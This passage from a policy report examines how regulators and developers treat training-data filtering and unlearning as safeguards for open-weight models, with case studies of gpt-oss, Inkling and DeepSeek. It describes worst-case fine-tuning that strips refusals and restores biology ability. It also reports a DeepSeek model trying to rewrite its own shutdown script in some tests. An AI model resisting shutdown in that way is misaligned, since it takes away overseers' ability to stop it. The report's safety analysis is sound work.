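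The draft is also more flexible about weight security than the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The institute recommends strong protection only where necessary, and is mainly concerned with unauthorised access. A developer that publishes its weights authorises everyone to access them, so it would have to show that the model is acceptably safe whoever uses it.

The institute recommends that, after release, developers of open-weight models keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with download sites to deal with versions intended to increase misuse. If someone restored a filtered model's missing knowledge and posted the result, a site could take it down. Private copies would survive, but a novice would have more trouble finding one.

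### How much to disclose about a filter

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends regular transparency reports that include, when possible, the sources of training data and the criteria for selecting and filtering it. It also recommends that the reports describe the model's safeguards in as much detail as possible without making them ineffective.

Training-data filtering is easier to discuss openly than some other protections. Details of a classifier might help someone write a request that it fails to catch, but a general description of a data filter does not restore the missing knowledge. A developer could publish how much data it removed, how it tested the filter and how many hazardous documents it estimates the filter missed.

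Some details would still be dangerous to publish. An attacker could use a list of the removed documents to study the subject or to find the material needed to retrain the model. For chemistry and biology, the institute advises particular care before sharing information about specific pathogens or detailed routes to harm. Independent auditors could examine such details in private, much as the British government suggested in 2023.

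### What commenters wanted to change

The institute published its first draft in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. NIST says it wrote the second draft partly to make the guidelines proportionate and useful for developers of open models. The AI Alliance, which supports open development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

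Some commenters worried that the draft asked too much of an immature science. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, welcomed the institute's openness about how hard it is to evaluate safeguards, but wanted it to label practices that depended on future research as aspirational. That label would fairly describe unlearning as a defence against someone who can retrain the model. But applying it to testing as well would remove the draft's most useful condition, because a developer could then rely on a filter without showing that it worked.

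In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked AISI to distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on how people use a system. This distinction matters for knowledge removal because developers have to identify the dangerous knowledge in advance. The center also wanted a way to report misuse after deployment. Such reports would be especially valuable for open-weight models, because the developer can't watch what users do.

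Other groups focused on the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) drew on its own research into openness and malicious use. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the expanded advice for other companies in the supply chain but proposed five changes, the first concerning risk thresholds.

Adding thresholds would do the most to make the advice on knowledge removal usable. A developer would know what standard its filtered model had to meet, and outsiders could check whether it did. But researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger, and an official threshold based on a poor test could lead to the approval of a weak filter.

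### What happened to the US draft

The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025, with comments due by mid-March. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST still describes the guidelines as a draft. They may yet return in some form, but nearly two years after publication, developers should treat them as unfinished advice, not a current federal standard.

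The new centre has different priorities. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists five: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include some work on misuse, but dangerous biological knowledge is not on the list.

Later publications in the same series deal mainly with measurement. Executive Gov reports that the draft of AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4 covers practices and challenges after deployment. Better measurement would help developers judge a filter, but these publications don't replace the earlier advice on which safeguards to use.

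CAISI also evaluates open-weight models from Chinese developers. NIST's listed announcements include evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. The centre does not control how those companies choose their training data, but its results could still influence other developers' decisions about filtering, because assessing marginal risk requires knowing what public models can already do. It would be important to know how capable those models are both as downloaded and after further training.

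Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute contributed more directly to the evidence by helping to write *Deep Ignorance*. The institute's July 2026 guidance on what developers lose when they release weights is a reason to try knowledge removal, but it does not settle how much risk they may accept afterwards.

The White House has meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the four-point plan focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls, and that the United States continues to rely on self-regulation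 under it.

Independent audits could significantly improve knowledge removal as a safeguard if auditors could inspect the filtered data and repeat the developer's attempts to restore the removed knowledge. NIST's draft guidelines describe many of the records auditors would need, including the filtering criteria, the red-teaming results and the planned level of access to the model. Auditors would still have to decide how much resistance to further training is enough, which the guidelines leave to the developer.

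## What do the EU code of practice and US state laws require?

The European Union's code of practice and the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. The EU code comes closest, because it lists data filtering as an example safeguard and requires developers who sign it to choose safeguards robust enough for how they plan to release the model. For an open-weight release, this favours filtering over refusal training and unlearning. The state laws mainly make large developers publish their own safety rules, so filtering matters under them mostly when a company includes it in those rules.

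### Who has to follow the EU code

The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on these duties.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. But they warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold, and asked the European Commission, which enforces these rules, to keep the focus on the most advanced models. Otherwise the duties could apply to open-weight models that are far less capable.

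Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not remove these duties. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk, as Zacherl (2025) shows in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial edition of the text. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already included this limit. The third draft came out in March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, four months before the final version.

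Signing the code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, are not on the list either. Several of the developers most affected by the rules on open weights have therefore not promised to follow them.

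Those companies must still obey the Act if they offer a covered model in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must demonstrate compliance by other means. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the code may influence how the Commission judges them because officials also use it to assess alternative approaches. Signing brings some advantages, including less paperwork, but it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

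### How the code treats filtering and unlearning

Measure 5.1 of the safety chapter requires signatories to use appropriate safety mitigations and lists eight examples. The first is "filtering and cleaning training data". The others include input and output filters, refusal training, gradual access and tools that help other organisations reduce the risk.

The chapter gives one example of filtering, which is removing data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as writing reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. This is a different problem from dangerous knowledge. Elsewhere, the chapter distinguishes a model's tendencies from its capabilities, and it lists the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a capability.

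A developer could still count a biology filter under this measure. The illustration is only one example, and signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, to assess and reduce systemic risk. Removing weapons knowledge serves that purpose. But nothing in the wording suggests that the drafters considered such filters an important defence against biological misuse.

The list does not include unlearning, so unlearning gets the grade "silence". A developer who wanted to rely on it would have to argue that it counts as a change to a model's behaviour or as one of the "other emerging safety mitigations". Filtering gets the grade "credit" because a developer may use it to help show that the risk is acceptable, if there is evidence that it works.

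### What a filter on an open-weight model must withstand

Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Developers must consider their release strategy when judging whether safeguards are robust enough.

A filter that is adequate for a hosted model could therefore be inadequate for an open-weight one. Safeguards that developers add after training would have difficulty passing the test for an open-weight release because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a little further training can undo them. The case for filtering is much stronger, but the published experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about a model large enough to fall under these rules.

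The drafters did not say how many training steps or how much text a safeguard should withstand. They did set rules for finding out:

- Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what the model can do. Further training is one of the examples.
- They must at least match the skill of the people who might realistically misuse the model.
- They must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on it.
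- They must consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective in the future.

If a filter is the main reason to believe that published weights are safe, the third rule requires the developer to test it much more thoroughly than a filter backed up by classifiers and monitoring.

The second rule leaves the most room for disagreement, because the developer chooses which attackers are realistic. For theft, the code describes outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cyber security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, but it has no similar description of the people who might retrain a published model. A group with that much money could easily pay for the computing power to retrain one, so a test based on such a group would mostly measure whether it could obtain suitable text.

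Testers also need enough time, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. That should allow several attempts at further training, but preparing good training material could take longer, especially if specialists need to write or check it.

### Deciding whether to publish

Each signatory must set its own measurable risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, based at least partly on what a model can do. These tiers work much like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The signatory must then explain why a model that stays within the limits the company chose poses an acceptable risk.

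Measure 4.1 also requires the company to leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get round the safeguards. All three are serious for a filtered open-weight model. Users can connect it to better search tools, the testers may have retrained it on poor material, and one skilled person can share a retrained copy with everyone else.

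In the earlier example, the filtered model scored 50 after a modest amount of further training and 70 after much more. Suppose the company sets its highest acceptable tier at 60 and adds a margin of 15 points. The model would then have to stay below 45 after any further training that the company considered realistic. Even if the larger effort was beyond any likely attacker, the model would fail with its score of 50. With a margin of 5 points, the limit would be 55 and the model would pass. The code does not specify which margin is right.

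Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has judged the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, the signatory must address it before proceeding. It can add safeguards and reassess the model, and must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model where necessary.

Withdrawing or recalling a model does little after an open release, so the forward-looking part of this rule is especially important for open-weight developers. A developer that expects its filter to work today but better public datasets to defeat it within a year needs to act before publication.

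One of the examples under Measure 5.1 is keeping the weights private at first and widening access as the company learns how people use the model. This resembles the hosted trial that the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested.

### What the developer has to tell regulators

Some company frameworks require a company to justify its safeguards only when a model reaches a certain threshold, so a filter that keeps the model below that threshold can escape scrutiny. The EU code mostly prevents this. A signatory normally has to assess every covered model before putting it on the market, whatever tier the model reaches, and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

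The report must describe all the safety mitigations the company has used, how they meet the robustness requirement, and their limitations. A good description of a filter would include which subjects it covered, how much hazardous text it probably missed, and what happened when testers trained the model further. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

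This comparison probably does not oblige a developer to train a second, unfiltered model. The drafters ask companies to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that never refuses, "if it exists". A developer that filtered its training data from the start could supply a version of the filtered model without refusal training. A developer that used unlearning would most obviously supply the version from before unlearning, which would let evaluators see how much unlearning had changed the model.

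Companies must normally have independent evaluators test the model too, and must give them relevant training data where appropriate. The evaluators could then examine what a filter removed and what it missed. But "where appropriate" leaves room for a company to refuse, perhaps because the removed documents are dangerous or commercially sensitive.

The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold. For a filtered open-weight model, one condition might be that someone publishes a version with the missing knowledge restored. The company would then have to update its report.

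A signatory can avoid some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met certain conditions. The company must consider known differences in safeguards, so equal benchmark scores are not enough. If a developer stopped filtering after the older version, it could not rely on that version when the change might materially increase the risk. The same reasoning should apply if the older model was hosted and the new one is open-weight.

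The public may learn much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive information.

### Protecting useful biology

The opening principles of the safety chapter encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". The drafters acknowledge that such precision takes more technical effort. The principle could influence how companies and the AI Office interpret the obligations, but it does not require any particular method.

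Preserving useful science is hard to reconcile with the robustness requirement, because broader filters tend to be more durable but remove more of that science. A developer that filtered out all of virology could more easily argue that its safeguard was robust, but would find it harder to argue that it had preserved useful medical knowledge.

Token-level filtering and modular training may reduce the conflict, and the principle gives companies a reason to fund such research. Until these methods work at a larger scale, an open-weight developer will probably have to give up some legitimate biology knowledge to make the filter durable, and the word "unduly" allows for that loss.

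### Security rules that end on publication

The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do not clearly explain how a company could publish weights that its own security rules require it to protect. The code avoids this problem because Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect a model from theft and unauthorised release only until they make the weights publicly available or securely delete them.

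The code treats an open release as a safety decision and does not also count it as a security failure. Developers must still assess the risk, use robust safeguards and decide whether the risk is acceptable, so an open release may still be hard to justify.

Any model less capable than at least one model that people can already download is exempt from the security duties. This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, since stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that was new. The exemption applies only to security, not to the rules on safety mitigations.

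It is unclear how the exemption applies to a filtered model. Suppose a new model knows less biology than a public one but is better at programming. The text refers to the model's capabilities in general, so the biology filter alone probably would not entitle the developer to the exemption.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). It can also restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

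The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cyber security, safety and copyright, and followed several security incidents at large AI companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

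In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a powerful threat for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the Commission could only stop the developer from distributing it further and use fines to deter the next careless release. The Commission's most useful power over open weights is therefore its ability to examine a model before release.

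It may not have enough people to do this often. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit. Checking a filter properly takes specialists in both biology and machine learning, and enough computing power to retrain a large model.

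The regulators also depend heavily on companies' own choices. Martino Lena points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. For a filtered model, when the developer stops further training can determine whether it passes.

GovAI found that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. It recommends that they report how well their safeguards resist biological misuse, and that they link each capability threshold to specific responses. The second recommendation could matter a great deal for knowledge removal, because a company would have to say in advance whether it would respond to a dangerous level of biological ability by filtering the next model's training data, adding classifiers or keeping the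 weights private.

### What the state laws ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations based on its assessments, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model.

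The law does not require filtering, unlearning or any other specific technique, or set a standard for how well safeguards must resist further training. A company could meet the requirement to describe its mitigations with a framework that relied on refusal training alone, even if it planned to publish the weights. The company itself would decide whether those mitigations were adequate, though it would have to explain how it reached that decision.

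SB 53 gives filtering some indirect support. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company would risk violating it by advertising a filter as a strong barrier after its own tests had shown otherwise. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion to dismiss dangerous answers just because a rival's open-weight model would give them too.

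Like the EU code, SB 53 does not treat publishing weights as a security breach. Its provision on protecting weights covers unreleased models and unauthorised transfers.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will similarly require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. Faster reporting could help other developers and the authorities react if someone misuses a retrained model, but the company that released the original model might not know about the misuse.

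Some companies have written separate frameworks for these laws, and OpenAI has described how its practices align with the EU code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. If a company's framework for California promised to filter hazardous biology from every large model, the state could penalise it for failing to do so. Filtering could therefore have a legal force that it lacks in a voluntary framework, but the threat of penalties may discourage companies from making specific promises.

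### What an auditor could ask about a filter

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

If a company lists filtering among its safeguards, an auditor could usefully ask:

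- Did the filter cover all the training data, including the higher-quality text that developers often add near the end?
- How did the company estimate the number of hazardous documents the filter missed?
- Did testers try to restore the knowledge in the same version of the model that the company published?
- Who decided that the testers had done enough, and what result would have stopped the release?

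The answer to the last question would be especially revealing, because a company that chose its limit after seeing the test results could make almost any filter look adequate. Setting the limit before testing would let a company show that it had followed its own rule.

Most of the large developers' main frameworks do not mention a filter, so an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its published framework would have less reason to ask about one. The auditor could still ask how the company knew that its other safeguards would survive the release of the weights, and a company without a filter might find that question harder to answer.

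Annual audits may also come too late. A developer could publish a model in January and receive the auditor's criticism the following winter, after people had downloaded the model millions of times. The developer could use the findings to improve the filter for its next model, but they could affect the current model only if the auditor examined it before the weights became public.

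## How has knowledge removal figured in actual open-weight releases?

Developers have filtered dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight language models, but in the best-documented cases they gave other reasons for releasing the weights. OpenAI filtered the data for its gpt-oss models in 2025, but based its release decision on how dangerous the larger model could become after hostile modification and how that model compared with those already public. Thinking Machines Lab used much the same reasoning for its Inkling models in 2026. DeepSeek's rules of December 2026 could give knowledge removal a larger role, but they are only days old.

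Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for publishing weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which covers specialised biology models. The language-model releases described below offer much less support for the claim.

### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify them. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

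OpenAI removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data for its gpt-oss models by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers this filtering in one sentence of its training data description. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

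Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than filtering it, because halving discards harmless biology at the same rate as hazardous documents and leaves many of the hazardous ones in. A large model could still learn the hazardous material from what remains.

OpenAI did not give the share of documents its filter removed or estimate how many hazardous ones it missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was nearly as strict as the ones O'Brien and colleagues tested.

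### How OpenAI tested the worst case

OpenAI first tested the version of the model it intended to publish and found it below the "High" threshold in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. It then asked whether an attacker could push the model over that threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber security.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. For their biology tests, they made one version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and another that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology. OpenAI kept both versions private.

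Few novices could do this, and the researchers note that assembling some of the training material took more expertise than a novice would have. They wanted an upper bound, so their test also covers some cases in which a skilled group modifies a model and shares the result.

The study clearly improved on earlier practice. According to the study, developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. It cites the technical reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples.

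OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the worst-case versions did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI requires a case for its safeguards only when a model reaches that threshold, so it never had to show that the filter was robust.

### What kept the model below the threshold

In the biology tests, the worst-case model did well on questions about written knowledge but badly on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

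| Test | What it measures | Human comparison | Worst-case gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form risk questions | Knowledge relevant to creating a biological threat | Expert baseline | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Solving problems in virology experiments | Average of 40% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is obscure outside the field | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for experts' consensus | Between the two |
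| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for experts' consensus | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench with three questions on each of 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves, so a model could not have seen the answers online. A "strong expert" here is one who scored at the 80th percentile of the PhD scientists who took the test.

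ProtocolQA was especially important. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, explains that o3, a hosted OpenAI model close to the threshold, had already beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations, but not on ProtocolQA. OpenAI received an outside recommendation to drop this test from the threshold decision because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap.

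The weakness that kept gpt-oss below "High" was therefore mostly practical. A data filter is meant to remove written knowledge, which was the modified model's strongest area. The filter may have lowered the troubleshooting scores a little, but the results give no evidence that it caused the weakness.

The released version scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so its score would have been a misleading measure of what the model could do. After OpenAI removed the refusals, but before any extra training in biology, the model seemed able to bring together information on all five of the test's stages of creating a biological threat. It could use a web browser during this test, so the result does not show how much of the information was in its weights and is weak evidence about the filter. The result is still relevant to the release, because someone who downloads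 the model can also connect it to a browser.

### Did removing biology data make a difference?

OpenAI's researchers tested the effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data by comparing it with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because its biology data had not been halved. After they trained away o4-mini's refusals as they had gpt-oss's, the two models performed about equally well, and the researchers described gpt-oss's biology results as "not off trend".

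They concluded that filtering had not produced easy gains. They also suggested that an attacker might not gain much, or at least not quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker would have little to restore if the model is already about as good at biology as it would have been without filtering.

The comparison is only weak evidence against filtering in general. The researchers name the halved datasets as the relevant difference between the two models. They do not say whether o4-mini's data had also passed through the GPT-4o filter, and if it had, the comparison could not measure that filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter flagged, a far more drastic step than halving.

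A version of gpt-oss trained on the full biology datasets would probably have scored about the same, stayed below "High" and been released anyway. Knowledge removal therefore looks like an early precaution that OpenAI turned out not to need for this release.

### The comparison with models already public

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give the public noticeably more dangerous biological ability than existing open-weight models did. The researchers say they gave this question more weight than in earlier releases because they would not be able to intervene meaningfully once the weights were public.

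OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four further sets of tests and found the worst-case gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points ahead of the DeepSeek model when both could browse the web. While OpenAI was still working on the comparison, two other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI's follow-up tests indicated that these models were competitive with the worst-case gpt-oss, and the company concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

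The gap remained on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three Chinese models, even before the extra biology training. The researchers accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

They also point out that the comparison was uneven because they did not train the rival models further or give them the same tools. The rivals' worst case was probably worse than their measured scores, so gpt-oss may have added even less risk than the comparison showed.

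This is an example of how one company's release can make the next one easier to justify. If Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had come out a few months later, OpenAI would have had to defend releasing a model that was ahead of the best public one, and a stricter filter might have been one way to reduce that lead.

### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang examined OpenAI's methods as outside reviewers before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Partly as a result, OpenAI added training material on laboratory procedures, ran a new troubleshooting test and separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability, a distinction that is essential for judging knowledge removal.

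The data filter was largely outside the review. OpenAI asked METR for recommendations on bringing out dangerous abilities or adding evaluations, and only ones that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of these guidelines also covered safeguards. METR made one low-priority suggestion about safeguards, which OpenAI did not adopt. METR also did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

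METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for classifying a model as "High", and it asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

Without them, outsiders cannot tell how close the worst-case model came to the threshold. If it was far below, the filter made no difference to the outcome. If it was just below, even a small effect from the filter could have mattered, and OpenAI should have measured that effect much more carefully.

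OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also left out at least one plausible route to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but it might have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined and would have good reason to teach the model whatever biology it lacked. Other people could then use the retrained model without doing any training.

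METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Reusing the results for a later release

OpenAI later trained the gpt-oss models further to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check whether text breaks a written policy. In its technical report, OpenAI says it used no additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it concluded that the earlier worst-case results still applied.

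Here OpenAI explicitly gave the absence of certain training data as a reason for its safety judgement. This was a modest use of the idea, because it claimed only that the new models were no more dangerous than the old ones. The argument is reasonable because the original study had already covered far more aggressive changes, but it would not work for a developer whose new model had learned much more science.

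### Inkling and the case for staged release

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), neither model is among the most capable available, so the company mainly considered whether they would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models, which by then included gpt-oss.

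The company tested what the models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, covered weapons and cyber security. The company also ran its own worst-case study, in which it trained the model further. It concluded from these evaluations that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

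Thinking Machines Lab did more than compare test scores. In its view, showing that a model does not extend the most dangerous abilities is important but not sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling's accessibility, handling of images and sound, or ease of customisation would make existing abilities easier to misuse.

The company wants to know whether selecting the training data, or intervening after training, can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but it calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". This fairly describes the evidence for large models and explains why a company might study filtering without relying on it to justify a release.

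Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access to more dangerous models in stages. A developer might first offer monitored access through its own servers, then let customers train the model there, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. A model that seems too risky today could become acceptable later, as organisations repair their systems and improve their defences.

Staging has a practical advantage over filtering because a developer can adjust it after seeing how the model performs. But a developer that expects to reach the final stage still has to decide before training whether to filter the training data.

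### Has a biological threshold stopped a release?

The hardest case is a model that its developer judges too dangerous in biology but wants to publish anyway, and neither gpt-oss nor Inkling was one. Shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having that level of ability, which it rates "High" in biology, but it hosted that product and could rely on monitoring and account controls.

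The closest example of a withheld model is Meta's Muse Wonder, but Meta's stated reasons, security and performance, are too general to show that it withheld the model because of a biological threshold. Meta has also not specified what its data filters remove, so it is unclear whether filtering helped Muse Spark Open qualify for release.

### What DeepSeek disclosed before its new policy

The three open-weight models in OpenAI's main comparison all came from Chinese developers, so the baseline depends heavily on what those companies choose to publish. DeepSeek's practice is the best documented, though until recently its record was also thin. DIGITIMES, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of severe risks without publishing the details. Experts attributed such discretion to a wish to avoid damaging market confidence.

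In a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek describes the training data for its V3 base model as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added deliberately. The company does not state in that passage whether it removed hazardous biology from the data.

DeepSeek has since become more open, commissioning Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed on the fee in advance.

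Publishing a model's weights can remove much of the protection that a provider's filters give. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of tests with the provider's filters on, and in 40 per cent without them. The test did not involve biology, but a similar gap could appear wherever a developer relies on software around the model.

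### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The company remains committed to open weights, but it will now approve hosted access and weight releases separately. It will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones in each area. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the three resulting tiers.

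| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of unacceptable risks, strict safeguards, testing without outside filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by its ethics committee |
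| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

As one of its general protections, DeepSeek reviews the sources of its pretraining data and strictly cleans and filters the text. 程 describes this as part of making the model itself safer, but nothing indicates that the filters look for weapons knowledge in particular. DeepSeek's policy deserves the grade "mention" on that point.

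Two other provisions could give knowledge removal more weight. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which favours filtering training data over monitoring and output filters. Most of the other companies' frameworks leave this distinction implicit. DeepSeek also evaluates how well its safeguards work, so with good evidence it could in principle give data filtering "credit" by lowering its estimate of risk.

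Under the other provision, DeepSeek can pause a release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The provision is unusually direct in accepting removal as a way to make an otherwise unacceptable release possible.

However, DeepSeek would reach this point with a finished model, and filtering the training data would require another training run. Unlearning would be quicker, but the model could then look safe when the original tests were repeated, even though the ability was easy to restore.

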